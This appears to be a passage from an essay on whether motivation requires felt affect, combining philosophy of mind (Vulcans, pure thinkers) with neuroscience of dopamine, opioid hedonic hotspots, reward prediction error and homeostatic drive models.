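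Luke Roelofs takes a position between Smithies and Chalmers, holding that the consciousness that matters morally is *motivating* consciousness, the kind that gives its subject reasons to act. Pleasure and pain are clear examples, and Chalmers notes that conscious beliefs about value may be too. Roelofs does not say which kinds of consciousness can give reasons to act and, according to Shepherd, is unsure whether Vulcans are possible.

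### Does pleasure drive every decision?

Smithies allows that Vulcans might have motivation, but Carruthers (2024) gives a reason to doubt that anyone's motivation is like theirs. In *Human Motives*, he defends a form of motivational hedonism, the theory that people do everything to gain pleasure and to avoid pain and displeasure. He bases it on his account of how people respond to imagined outcomes.

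Carruthers denies that this makes everyone selfish. He thinks pleasure represents its object as good, roughly as perception represents a tomato as red. Suppose a woman thinks of giving money to flood victims and is pleased to imagine them sleeping in dry beds. Her pleasure represents their having dry beds as good, so she can give the money for their sake rather than to enjoy the feeling.

If Carruthers is right, no human has ever decided anything the way the Vulcan astronomer does. Even a human astronomer who says she got up only because the work was important would have felt some pleasure at the thought of photographing the comet or displeasure at the thought of missing it, or had an unconscious response of the same kind.

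However, Carruthers thinks that desires also include an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless something inhibits it. This urge influences decisions only indirectly, because inhibiting it can take effort, which is unpleasant. A creature with such urges but no pleasure or displeasure might do a great deal without ever deciding to.

The theory also doesn't show that Vulcans are impossible. Heathwood (2006) observes in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* that the claim that everyone is motivated only by pleasure and pain is most naturally a claim about human psychology, not about what is conceivable. Carruthers relies on the sciences of decision and affect, which study humans and other animals. Chalmers points out that in 1999 Carruthers himself imagined a man called Phenumb, who feels pain but has no affect associated with his desires.

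According to Carruthers's theory, a Vulcan would lack the common scale that pleasure and displeasure provide for comparing options. If the astronomer had to choose between photographing the comet and sitting with a sick neighbour, she would need another way to compare them, perhaps by ranking them in order of importance. So premise 2 could be true of a human brain in a vat, which would still make decisions as human brains do, but false of a mind with no biology.

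### Losing a feeling and never having had one

Chalmers also draws on Kent Berridge's distinction in neuroscience between "liking", the brain's pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts. Neuroscientists argue that each can occur without the other. Chalmers infers that motivation does not require affect, and then says it is hard to see why a being without even the capacity for affect could not, in principle, be motivated.

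The second step is less secure than the first. A woman who goes deaf at forty can still speak, but she learned to speak by hearing, so we should not infer that a child born deaf will pick up speech in the same way. "Wanting" might depend on "liking" similarly. A man may still feel drawn to cigarettes he no longer enjoys, but perhaps only because he once enjoyed them.

The evidence also does not fit Vulcans very well. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward and does not require judging that anything is important. A creature with only "wanting" would be more like Radioman than like the astronomer. Neither "liking" nor "wanting" needs to be conscious, so separating them is not the same as separating motivation from *felt* affect. Smithies also counts feelings of desire as affect in their own right, so by his definition a smoker who craves a cigarette without enjoying it would still have affect.

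Berridge's distinction is still a good reply to the claim that motivation and pleasure are the same thing. Whether a being that had never felt anything could be motivated depends on where its motivation would come from. We can imagine a creature that got its M states directly from evolution or a designer. None of the critics discussed here has found a contradiction in that, so they have not shown that premise 2 holds for every possible mind. But being able to imagine such a creature is poor evidence that anyone could make one.

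This uncertainty matters most for minds with no biology and for brains grown in a vat. A brain removed after thirty years in a body would already have goals shaped by pleasure and pain. The dissociation is more relevant to that brain, because it suggests that some motivation could continue after the feelings had gone.

### Pure thinkers

Vulcans have goals, but Chalmers also considers conscious minds that might have none. He imagines "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about subjects like mathematics and philosophy but no senses, no affect and no motivation to act. They resemble the medieval philosopher Avicenna's flying man. Chalmers also imagines a more extreme version of the Weather Watchers that can perceive and think about the world but doesn't want or feel anything.

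Chalmers sees a difficulty with both. Making a judgement is arguably a mental action, and a mind that keeps working on mathematics seems to want to think about mathematics. A pure thinker might have no desire to think, only a brute disposition to do so, but he is not sure this is possible.

Whether a mind needs a motive to think may depend on the kind of thinking. Smithies describes creatures called Blobs, who drift on the ocean floor and have simple thoughts about what they perceive. A Blob that sees something red may think "That is red", but it is indifferent to whether red things are there, and even to whether it continues to exist. Its thought has a cause but does not seem to need a motive. A pure thinker's mathematical thoughts might come to it in the same way, as a tune comes into someone's head.

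Suppose a pure thinker is trying to prove that there is no largest prime number. It assumes there is one, multiplies all the primes together, and intends to add 1, because no prime on the list would then divide the result exactly. But it forgets to add the 1, notices that the proof does not work, and fixes it. To correct it on purpose, the thinker must favour a sound proof over a faulty one, but it need not be annoyed by the mistake or pleased to have fixed it. If a brute disposition produced the correction instead, the thinker might end up with the same proof, but it would not have been trying to get it right.

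## What dopamine and opioids do

Animals that lose nearly all their dopamine sit idle, and most of them would starve beside a full bowl. But they still seem to enjoy sugar when someone puts it in their mouths. This makes it hard to explain their idleness with the common idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, and that a brain without it has nothing to aim at because it enjoys nothing.

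### Where dopamine comes from and where it goes

The midbrain's dopamine cells lie mainly in two neighbouring clusters, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* (Dichter, Damiano and Allen, 2012), the substantia nigra sends fibres to the upper, or dorsal, part of the striatum, while the ventral tegmental area sends them to the cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a small region at the bottom of the striatum. The striatum is the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of the dopamine.

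When one of these cells fires, it releases dopamine into the narrow gap between the end of its fibre and the next cell. The dopamine binds to receptors on that cell, and a pump then returns it to the fibre. Cocaine blocks the pump, so the dopamine stays in the gap longer. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine mainly changes how strongly the receiving cells respond to other signals, such as those from the prefrontal cortex. It generally makes cells with one family of dopamine receptors more active and cells with another family less active.

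The idea that dopamine is pleasure comes largely from the neuroscientist Roy Wise. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors stop working for food, and Wise suggested that they stopped because food no longer gave them any pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that he later withdrew the suggestion, although by then it had become popular with journalists and many scientists.

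In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning. When the smell of bread draws a woman into a bakery, that pull is "wanting". Her brain's pleasure reaction when she bites into a roll is "liking". The next day she turns down the same street because she has learned where the bakery is. The three usually occur together, so we can't tell from watching her eat which of them dopamine supports.

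Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses quotation marks to distinguish "wanting" from ordinary, considered wanting. The sick man who ate soup on his doctor's advice wanted to recover, but the soup itself did not attract him.

### Rats that like sugar but will not eat

Rats can't say whether they enjoy their food, so Berridge and Robinson relied on the rats' facial reactions. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and rats have related reactions. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. A researcher can put the liquid straight into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to want it or do anything to get it.

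Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres, at a point where fibres from both midbrain clusters run close together. Twelve refused all food throughout the main test, although they had fresh chow and soft baby cereal in their cages. The researchers kept them alive by putting diluted condensed milk into their stomachs. Their analysis excluded any rat that began to eat, because they wanted to know whether "liking" could remain when "wanting" had gone.

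On average, the twelve rats had lost 90 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74 percent in the nucleus accumbens. In slow-motion video, they reacted to sugar with about as many tongue protrusions and paw licks as healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight rats that had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum showed more pleasure reactions than the healthy rats.

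The reactions might have been mere reflexes, since a rat whose brainstem has been cut off from the rest of its brain still sticks out its tongue at sugar. But such a rat can't learn to be disgusted by a sweet taste that has made it ill, because that requires the forebrain. So Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the rats without dopamine a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. After three pairings, the rats gaped at the drink much as healthy rats did. Their forebrains were still evaluating tastes, and they could learn a new dislike without dopamine.

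The evidence on the most extreme loss comes from only three rats, which had lost more than 99 percent of their dopamine in both regions. One of them still showed as many pleasure reactions to the drink as before, although all three showed more disgust.

Measuring pleasure by how rats lick gives a different answer. Rats lick in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar solution is weaker. A 2024 review, *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, describes experiments in which drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* offers the explanation that licking depends on "wanting" as well as "liking", because a rat has to approach a spout and choose to lick it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the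 facial reactions are the purer measure of pleasure, which is part of the dispute.

Evidence from people agrees with the evidence from facial reactions. Nangunoori, Tomycz and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, cite findings that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells, report pleasure much as other people do. They also cite an experiment in which a special diet lowered people's dopamine. The participants liked cocaine as much as before but seemed to crave it less. Researchers also found that mice with unusually high dopamine sought food more but showed no increase in "liking".

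### Hotspots for pleasure

If dopamine doesn't produce "liking", the brain's own opioids are better candidates. These chemicals, which include endorphins, act on the same receptors as morphine. Researchers have found small regions, called hedonic hotspots, where an opioid increases an animal's pleasure reactions to sweetness. There are hotspots in the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral pallidum just behind it, in two parts of the cortex and in the brainstem.

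Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another site where an opioid increases pleasure reactions, in an area at the base of the striatum that receives signals about smell. They injected a tiny amount of an opioid drug into the inner part of this area in 13 rats and then gave them weak sugar water. The rats' pleasure reactions rose to 173 percent of their level after an injection without the drug. In 12 other rats, the researchers injected the same drug a millimetre or two further out, and the reactions fell to 61 percent.

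Moving the injection very slightly reversed the effect, so opioids are not simply pleasure chemicals either. The drug also produced no visible reaction on its own; it only strengthened the rats' reaction to the pleasant taste of sugar. Two drugs that act on other receptors worked at least as well, roughly doubling the reactions at the inner site. According to Nangunoori and colleagues, opioids injected into parts of the nucleus accumbens outside its hotspot make rats seek more food without "liking" it more.

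None of these experiments establishes that a rat *feels* pleasure. Berridge's best evidence for unconscious "liking" and "wanting" comes from people. In one experiment, researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy, neutral or angry faces, too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers reported no change in mood, but those who had seen happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

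This result counts against the view that only felt pleasure can influence what people do. It is weaker evidence that people could act without any feelings, because the volunteers were already thirsty. The faces changed how much the volunteers drank, but did not give them the desire to drink. The volunteers may also have had slight feelings that the mood questions missed.

### Mice that starve beside their food

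A toxin can damage more than its target, so researchers also bred mice that could not make dopamine. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, Zhou and Palmiter (1995) switched off the gene for an enzyme that cells use to make dopamine. They then restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline, a related chemical, so that the mice would lack only dopamine.

Mice missing an enzyme needed to make dopamine seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating. In *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) report that untreated mice die at three weeks of age. Zhou and Palmiter reversed the condition by injecting L-DOPA, which the missing enzyme would have produced and which the brain turns into dopamine. Within minutes the mice were more active than ordinary mice and ate more. With regular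 injections they grew almost normally.

The mice had developed without dopamine, yet most of the brain circuits that use it looked normal and were ready to work as soon as it arrived. The mice could therefore recover quickly, without having to learn to be motivated.

Palmiter (2008) reports in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* that one injection restores activity and feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can test the same mouse with and without dopamine. Without it, the mice still prefer sugar, can learn where food is, and come to prefer a place where they have received a drug. For example, Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter found in *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* that mice without dopamine developed a strong preference for a place they associated with morphine, provided they also had caffeine to get them moving. Palmiter concludes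 that mice without dopamine lack the motivation to pursue goals.

Not everyone agrees that mice need dopamine to be motivated to eat. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* describes mice that had gone 72 hours without L-DOPA. During the first six hours of the night, when mice are most active, they started eating about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long eating, but they ate less. The researchers concluded that the mice were still motivated to eat. They had to provide a soft gel because the mice struggled with hard pellets, so some of the starvation in other experiments may come from difficulty in eating rather than indifference to food. However, these mice had survived only because of earlier L-DOPA, so they had already practiced eating with dopamine and may have gone to the food out of habit.

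Motivation is hard to separate from movement in experiments on dopamine, because dopamine affects both. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, researchers used a virus to restore dopamine to the dorsal striatum alone. The mice then pressed a lever for food as readily as ordinary mice, even when each reward required more presses than the last. The researchers took this to show that the mice had previously lacked motivation. But the dorsal striatum also helps to control movement, so restoring dopamine there could have made pressing easier as well as more attractive. In favour of the researchers' view, Berridge and Robinson note that rats without dopamine can still walk, chew and swallow, at least in some conditions, but do not use these movements to get food under their noses.

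### Climbing for a bigger meal

Removing all dopamine is a crude test because the animals then do so little. The neuroscientist John Salamone and his colleagues studied smaller losses by giving rats a choice. In one experiment, a rat could press a lever five times for a food pellet it liked or eat ordinary chow from the floor of the cage. Healthy rats mostly pressed the lever. Rats given a low dose of a dopamine-blocking drug, or with damage to the dopamine supply of the nucleus accumbens, pressed less and ate more chow.

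These rats still had an appetite, since they made up for the missing pellets with chow. Other experiments suggest that they also still cared which food they ate. Salamone's group put four pellets in one arm of a T-shaped maze and two in the other, with a 44-centimetre barrier in front of the larger meal. Healthy rats usually climbed the barrier, while rats with reduced dopamine tended to settle for the two pellets. The rats with reduced dopamine chose the four pellets again when the researchers removed the barrier, and many of them climbed it when the other arm was empty.

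So the animals could climb and preferred more food to less, but they had become less willing to make an effort for the extra food. *Putting desire on a budget* draws the same conclusion from Salamone's work. Changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers when the food is free, but it does change how hard the animal will work for its preferred food.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the "wanting" theory, which suggests that more dopamine should make a favourite food more attractive even when it takes no effort to get. Berridge could reply that stronger wanting shows only when there is an obstacle to getting the food. A man who would happily eat either an apple or a cake may choose the cake whether he wants it slightly or desperately, and we can tell the difference only when he has to walk a mile to get it.

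The distinction matters for the first premise, that acting on purpose requires favouring some outcomes over others. With less dopamine, Salamone's rats still favoured the larger meal, but that preference had less influence on what they did.

### Learning without dopamine

Dopamine also seems to be involved in learning about rewards. But if a mouse without dopamine never moves, it has no chance to learn, so a poor result in a maze would be weak evidence that learning requires dopamine.

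Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) solved this problem in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (this is not the Robinson who wrote with Berridge). They trained dopamine-deficient mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Some mice received salt water, some L-DOPA, and some caffeine, which makes mice active without using dopamine. Berridge's commentary, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), explains that the researchers gave the mice L-DOPA on a later day and tested them again. The mice trained on caffeine already knew where the food was, so they had learned it without dopamine, though they needed dopamine to show what they knew.

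In the lever experiment, dopamine-deficient mice given caffeine still failed to learn which of two levers produced food, and they were slow to collect the food they did earn. So dopamine may be unnecessary for learning where food is but important for learning how to get it.

### The prediction error

The most influential theory of dopamine's role in learning is that it signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. The usual formula is

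δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, and r is the reward the animal has just received in moving from situation s to situation s′. V(s) is the total future reward it expected while in s, and V(s′) is the total it expects now that it is in s′. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

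Wolfram Schultz recorded from the dopamine cells of monkeys while the monkeys learned that a cue, such as a light, came before a squirt of juice. Suppose the juice is worth 10 units and γ is 0.9. At first the monkey expects nothing when the light comes on, so the juice is a surprise and δ is 10.

The monkey then raises its estimate of what the light is worth. If it adds half of each error, the estimate will be 5 after one trial and 7.5 after two, and will gradually approach 10. We can assume that the monkey never knows when the next light will come, so it expects almost nothing while it waits. The errors are then as follows.

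| | First trial | After training | After training, but no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Juice is due | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The dopamine cells behaved much like this. They fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired when the light came on and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing briefly dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed how this firing matched the formula in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

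These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is pleasure. The trained monkey presumably still enjoyed its juice, but its dopamine cells no longer responded to it.

However, recordings alone cannot show what the dopamine is for. Berridge and Robinson argue that a burst at the light might mean that the light has become attractive, rather than that the monkey is updating a prediction. They also point out that some of these animals had been through 10,000 to 30,000 trials, so their responses may have become automatic. Experiments that control the cells directly are better evidence. According to Dichter and colleagues, making dopamine cells fire in bursts was enough to teach animals new responses, but making them fire steadily was not.

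This is compatible with the caffeine experiment, because dopamine bursts can be enough to teach an animal something even if the animal can also learn some things without them.

### What dopamine signals

Researchers still disagree about what the bursts represent. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that when something important happens, animals look back for what caused it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They rejected the view that animals learn mainly by predicting rewards and correcting their errors. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice got used to receiving sugar in that place, even though each drop should have been no more surprising than the last, and perhaps less.

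Qian and colleagues (2025) tested both theories in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that a smell predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original smell, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different smell announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The causal theory did not predict this, but the prediction-error theory did, provided we assume that mice also learn what to expect between trials. That assumption is reasonable, but it also shows how hard the theory is to refute, since δ depends on which situations we suppose the animal can tell apart.

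Others question whether dopamine teaches animals the value of things. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, watched mice learn that a sound came before a drink. How strongly a mouse's dopamine responded to the drink early on was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how its brain came to respond to the sound. They proposed that dopamine controls how quickly an animal learns from its own actions, and that something else supplies the error it learns from.

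In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), Markowitz and colleagues recorded dopamine in the dorsal striatum of mice as they wandered around an empty arena with no food or task. Dopamine rose and fell as the mice turned, reared and paused. It did not directly start these movements, but when it was high during a particular movement, the mice made that movement more often over the next few minutes. Dopamine also affected the mice's vigour, meaning how fast or forcefully they moved.

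This last result can be consistent with the mice that starve, because Markowitz's mice had a normal supply of dopamine that went up and down. An animal may need some dopamine to act at all, even if no particular burst triggers a particular movement. Effort may depend on dopamine in a similar way. *Motivational disturbances in rodent models of neuropsychiatric disorders* (Canonica and Zalachoras, 2022), a review of rodent research, links dopamine to circuits that weigh how desirable a reward is and how much effort it will take.

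These theories may describe different functions of dopamine, in different places and over different timescales. None of them equates dopamine with felt pleasure.

### What a brain without dopamine would lose

Mammals need dopamine for much of what they do on their own initiative, but rats that stopped eating for lack of dopamine still showed pleasure at the taste of sugar. The animal experiments therefore support fairly well the popular conclusion that without dopamine there is no action. They give poor support to the usual reasoning behind it, which is that action stops because pleasure does.

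However, these experiments do not show that premise 2 is false. "Liking" without "wanting" shows that pleasure is not enough to make an animal act. To refute the premise, we would need an animal that favoured one outcome over another without any affect. The mice with extra dopamine "wanted" food more without "liking" it more, but they still "liked" it.

A human brain cut off from its body would keep its dopamine and the machinery for "wanting". It would lose signals such as hunger, which normally make "wanting" stronger or weaker. If someone also removed its dopamine, we should expect it to do much less. The loss might not be total, because mice without any dopamine got through a maze when given caffeine. Also, a brain in a vat could only act mentally, while the experiments concern eating, running and pressing levers, and we have no measurements of how much a mouse thinks.

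Such a brain might resemble the mice in the maze, which preferred food and knew where it was, but did little to get it without dopamine. The woman who stopped paying into her pension was in a similar position.

The experiments show much less about a mind with no biology. A petrol car stops when its tank is empty, but that doesn't mean every vehicle needs petrol. Even among animals, different chemicals can play similar roles. Martin Hammer's *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning in honeybees* (1993) showed that stimulating a single nerve cell could replace sugar in teaching a bee to respond to a smell. That cell releases octopamine, not dopamine. The prediction-error formula has no term for any chemical, and computer scientists developed it for programs that learn by trial and error before anyone applied it to the brain.

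A program that calculates δ may not feel anything or care about the result. But if it lacks motivation, the absence of dopamine alone cannot explain why.

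## How bodily needs become drives

In the prediction-error formula, r stands for the reward an animal has just received, but the formula doesn't explain why juice is a reward. We gave the monkey's juice a fixed value of 10 units, but a monkey that had just drunk a litre of it would presumably care much less about the next squirt. An outcome's value depends partly on what the body lacks, so the brain needs some way to detect what is lacking.

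Hormones carry much of the information about the body's needs to the brain. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, responds to changes in three hormones. Leptin and insulin levels reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, and ghrelin reflects hunger. Other cells in the hypothalamus respond to these changes and excite the midbrain's dopamine cells, which also have their own receptors for all three hormones. Ghrelin makes the dopamine cells more active and increases eating, while leptin and insulin make them less active and reduce eating.

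A brain without a body would lose these signals, but losing them would not necessarily remove the drives. Low leptin normally means that the body is short of fat, so a brain that received no leptin might respond as if it were starving.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin propose a model that connects the state of the body to the r in the prediction-error formula. Every variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level, or set point. The drive measures how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

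D(H) = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the body's current state, hᵢ is the level of one variable, and h*ᵢ is that variable's set point. To calculate the drive, we raise the distance between each variable and its set point to the power n, add up the results, and take the mth root. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

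Suppose an animal regulates only its energy, with a set point of 100, and that n is 4 and m is 2. At a level of 80, it is 20 units short. The fourth power of 20 is 160,000, and the drive is the square root of that, 400. A meal that adds 10 units raises the level to 90, where the drive is 100, so the reward is 300. At a level of 95, the same meal takes the animal from 5 units below its set point to 5 units above, so the drive is unchanged and the reward is zero.

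| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal at 80 is 30 units short of water too, its drive starts at about 985 and the meal lowers it to about 906. The reward is only 79, though the animal is as hungry as before and the meal is the same size. Keramati and Gutkin note that hunger similarly reduces animals' interest in sex.

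In the model, an animal also has a motive to deal with a need promptly, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose our animal can either eat enough now to get from 80 to 100, or fall to 60 first and then eat enough to reach 100. Eating now earns a reward of 400. Waiting earns −1,200 and then 1,600, which also adds up to 400. But if γ, the number that discounts later rewards, is 0.9, the second plan is worth only 240. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time.

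Animals can learn to act before a need exists. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When researchers gave rats alcohol every day after the same cue, the drop shrank until it had almost disappeared by the eighth day. On the ninth day they presented the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In the model, this response is rewarding because the total departure from the set point is smaller than if the rats did nothing.

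If an animal regulates nothing, the sum in the formula has no terms, so the drive is always zero. Every outcome then yields zero reward, and the animal never learns to pursue anything. This is perhaps the clearest version of the idea that a mind without a body would do nothing.

However, Keramati and Gutkin do not think all rewards work this way. To explain overeating, they add a number T to the reward from very tasty food, whatever the animal's needs. The man who was full but ate a slice of cake is an example. If he is at his set point of 100 and the cake contains 10 units of energy, eating it is worth −100 to him without T, but 50 if T is 150. They also say their theory does not yet cover novelty or company, which have no obvious set point. So the result of zero applies only to rewards that depend on meeting a need.

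### Food that nobody tastes

The model descends from a theory by the psychologist Clark Hull that dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull thought that needs push animals to act and that relief from the push is the reward. Berridge describes several experiments that turned most researchers against this idea. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to a place where they expected milk to go directly into their stomachs. Dogs that received all their daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Rats also worked to switch on electrodes in their brains that made them start eating, which is hard to explain if hunger is a push that animals want to stop.

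Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it uses the taste of food to estimate how much the food will reduce the drive. Food that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so the estimate is zero. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs, even though both quenched their thirst.

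This accounts well for the rats and the milk, but the dogs are harder to explain. In the model, an animal stops eating because of what reaches its body, whatever the route, so the dogs should have eaten much less. Keramati and Gutkin could say that the dogs' food was tasty enough to have a large T, but then taste would explain most of their eating and their needs would explain very little.

Berridge concludes more generally that a need mainly strengthens the pull of whatever would satisfy it. Rats do not usually eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue for food can make them eat even when they are full. If he is right, giving a brain in a vat the hormonal signals of hunger might not move it to do much until something reminded it of food. The reminder could be imagined, because Berridge thinks vivid imagination may be enough to trigger "wanting" in people.

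### Rats that chase what disgusted them

An experiment with salt provides striking evidence that needs can change what an animal pursues. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with three metal levers that came out of the cage walls. (This is Mike Robinson, not one of the Robinsons in the dopamine experiments.) After the first lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever came before sugar water, and the third before nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

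After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats drugs that produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it and were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within a few seconds. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third one.

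The rats had always found the salt solution disgusting, and they had not tasted it since their need changed. When they tasted it later that day, they showed about 40 times as many pleasure reactions as on any earlier day. Several days later, after their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

Prediction errors alone cannot explain the first approach. An error changes a cue's value only after something turns out better or worse than expected, and nothing had yet happened to change the rats' learned dislike of the lever. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with the new state of their bodies.

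*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed representing this by adding to the learning formula a number, κ (kappa), that depends on the animal's current state. An appetite raises κ above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. When κ is exactly 1, the cue keeps its learned value. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt makes cues for salt more attractive, but not cues for sugar.

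In most cases, κ multiplies the reward associated with a cue. If a cue for food has a value of 2 and hunger raises κ to 3, the cue's value rises to 6. But multiplying by a positive number cannot turn repulsion into attraction. If the salt lever has a value of −1.3 and κ is 5, its value becomes −6.5, and the rat should avoid it even more strongly. For cases like this, Zhang and colleagues instead add the natural logarithm of κ to the cue's value. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the lever's value becomes about 0.3, and the rat approaches.

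Making κ negative would turn dislike into attraction, but it would also reverse the order of the animal's preferences. A rat that disliked three strengths of salt solution would become most attracted to the one it had disliked most. Adding the same amount to the value of each solution keeps them in order.

The model describes the rats' behaviour well, but it does not explain why a lack of sodium raises κ for salt in an animal that has never needed salt. It also has two versions, and we seem to need to know whether the cue's value has changed sign to choose between them. Keramati and Gutkin's approach better explains the effect of sodium loss. If a rat can predict that salt will follow the lever, and its brain treats saltiness as a sign of sodium, it can work out that the salt would bring it closer to its set point.

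Measurements of brain activity fit both accounts. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine cells below its resting level. When the rats were short of sodium, the same taste produced larger bursts of activity than sugar had. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of a separate group of rats for a protein that neurons make when they have been active. The need for salt alone increased the protein somewhat, but seeing the lever while in need increased it much more, especially in the nucleus accumbens.

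The researchers changed what the rats pursued by changing the signals that reached their brains. If a technician could imitate those signals in a brain in a vat, that brain might begin to crave things it had always hated, even though it had no body to benefit from them.

### Curiosity

Animals also seek things that do nothing for their bodies, such as information. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered macaque monkeys a drink of water that could be large or small. The monkeys preferred to find out in advance which they would get, although knowing did not change the amount. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version with three options, which revealed the size of the drink always, half the time, or never. The monkeys strongly preferred the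 first option to the second, and preferred the second to the third.

Many researchers conclude that information is a reward in its own right. According to the review *To know or not to know?*, dopamine cells respond to the value of information as they do to the value of food and water. Monkeys and people also want information more when they are more uncertain, much as they want food more when they are hungrier.

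The monkeys might have thought they had to look at the cue to get their drink. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* considers this possibility in a similar experiment, in which monkeys could search for a hidden cue. Whenever they had found the cue, the monkeys began licking about 0.8 seconds before the drink was due, so they did not seem to think that finding it produced the drink. But they also showed interest in the cue when they already knew what was coming, which curiosity cannot easily explain. They may have liked looking at the cue because it had so often come before water.

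Another explanation is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something. A monkey that learns early that a large drink is coming can enjoy the prospect for longer. If this is right, the monkeys chose information for the pleasure it gave them, and that pleasure still depended on a drink. The experiments would be stronger evidence for a non-bodily drive if the information had been about something the monkeys' bodies had no use for.

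Even so, Keramati and Gutkin's formula doesn't require the variables to be bodily. We could let h stand for an animal's uncertainty, with a set point of zero. Suppose a monkey's uncertainty about its drink is 1 unit. With the same n and m as before, the drive is 1, and an option that removes all the uncertainty yields a reward of 1. An option that does so half the time yields 0.5 on average, and an option that reveals nothing yields 0. This matches the monkeys' order of preference. The uncertainty will end anyway when the water arrives, but discounting makes it better to end it sooner, and monkeys do value early information more than late.

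A drive to reduce uncertainty would not fully explain curiosity. A creature that wanted only to reduce its uncertainty could settle in an empty room where nothing happened, but animals often go looking for new things. Placing the set point for uncertainty above zero might help, since a bored animal would then have too little of it.

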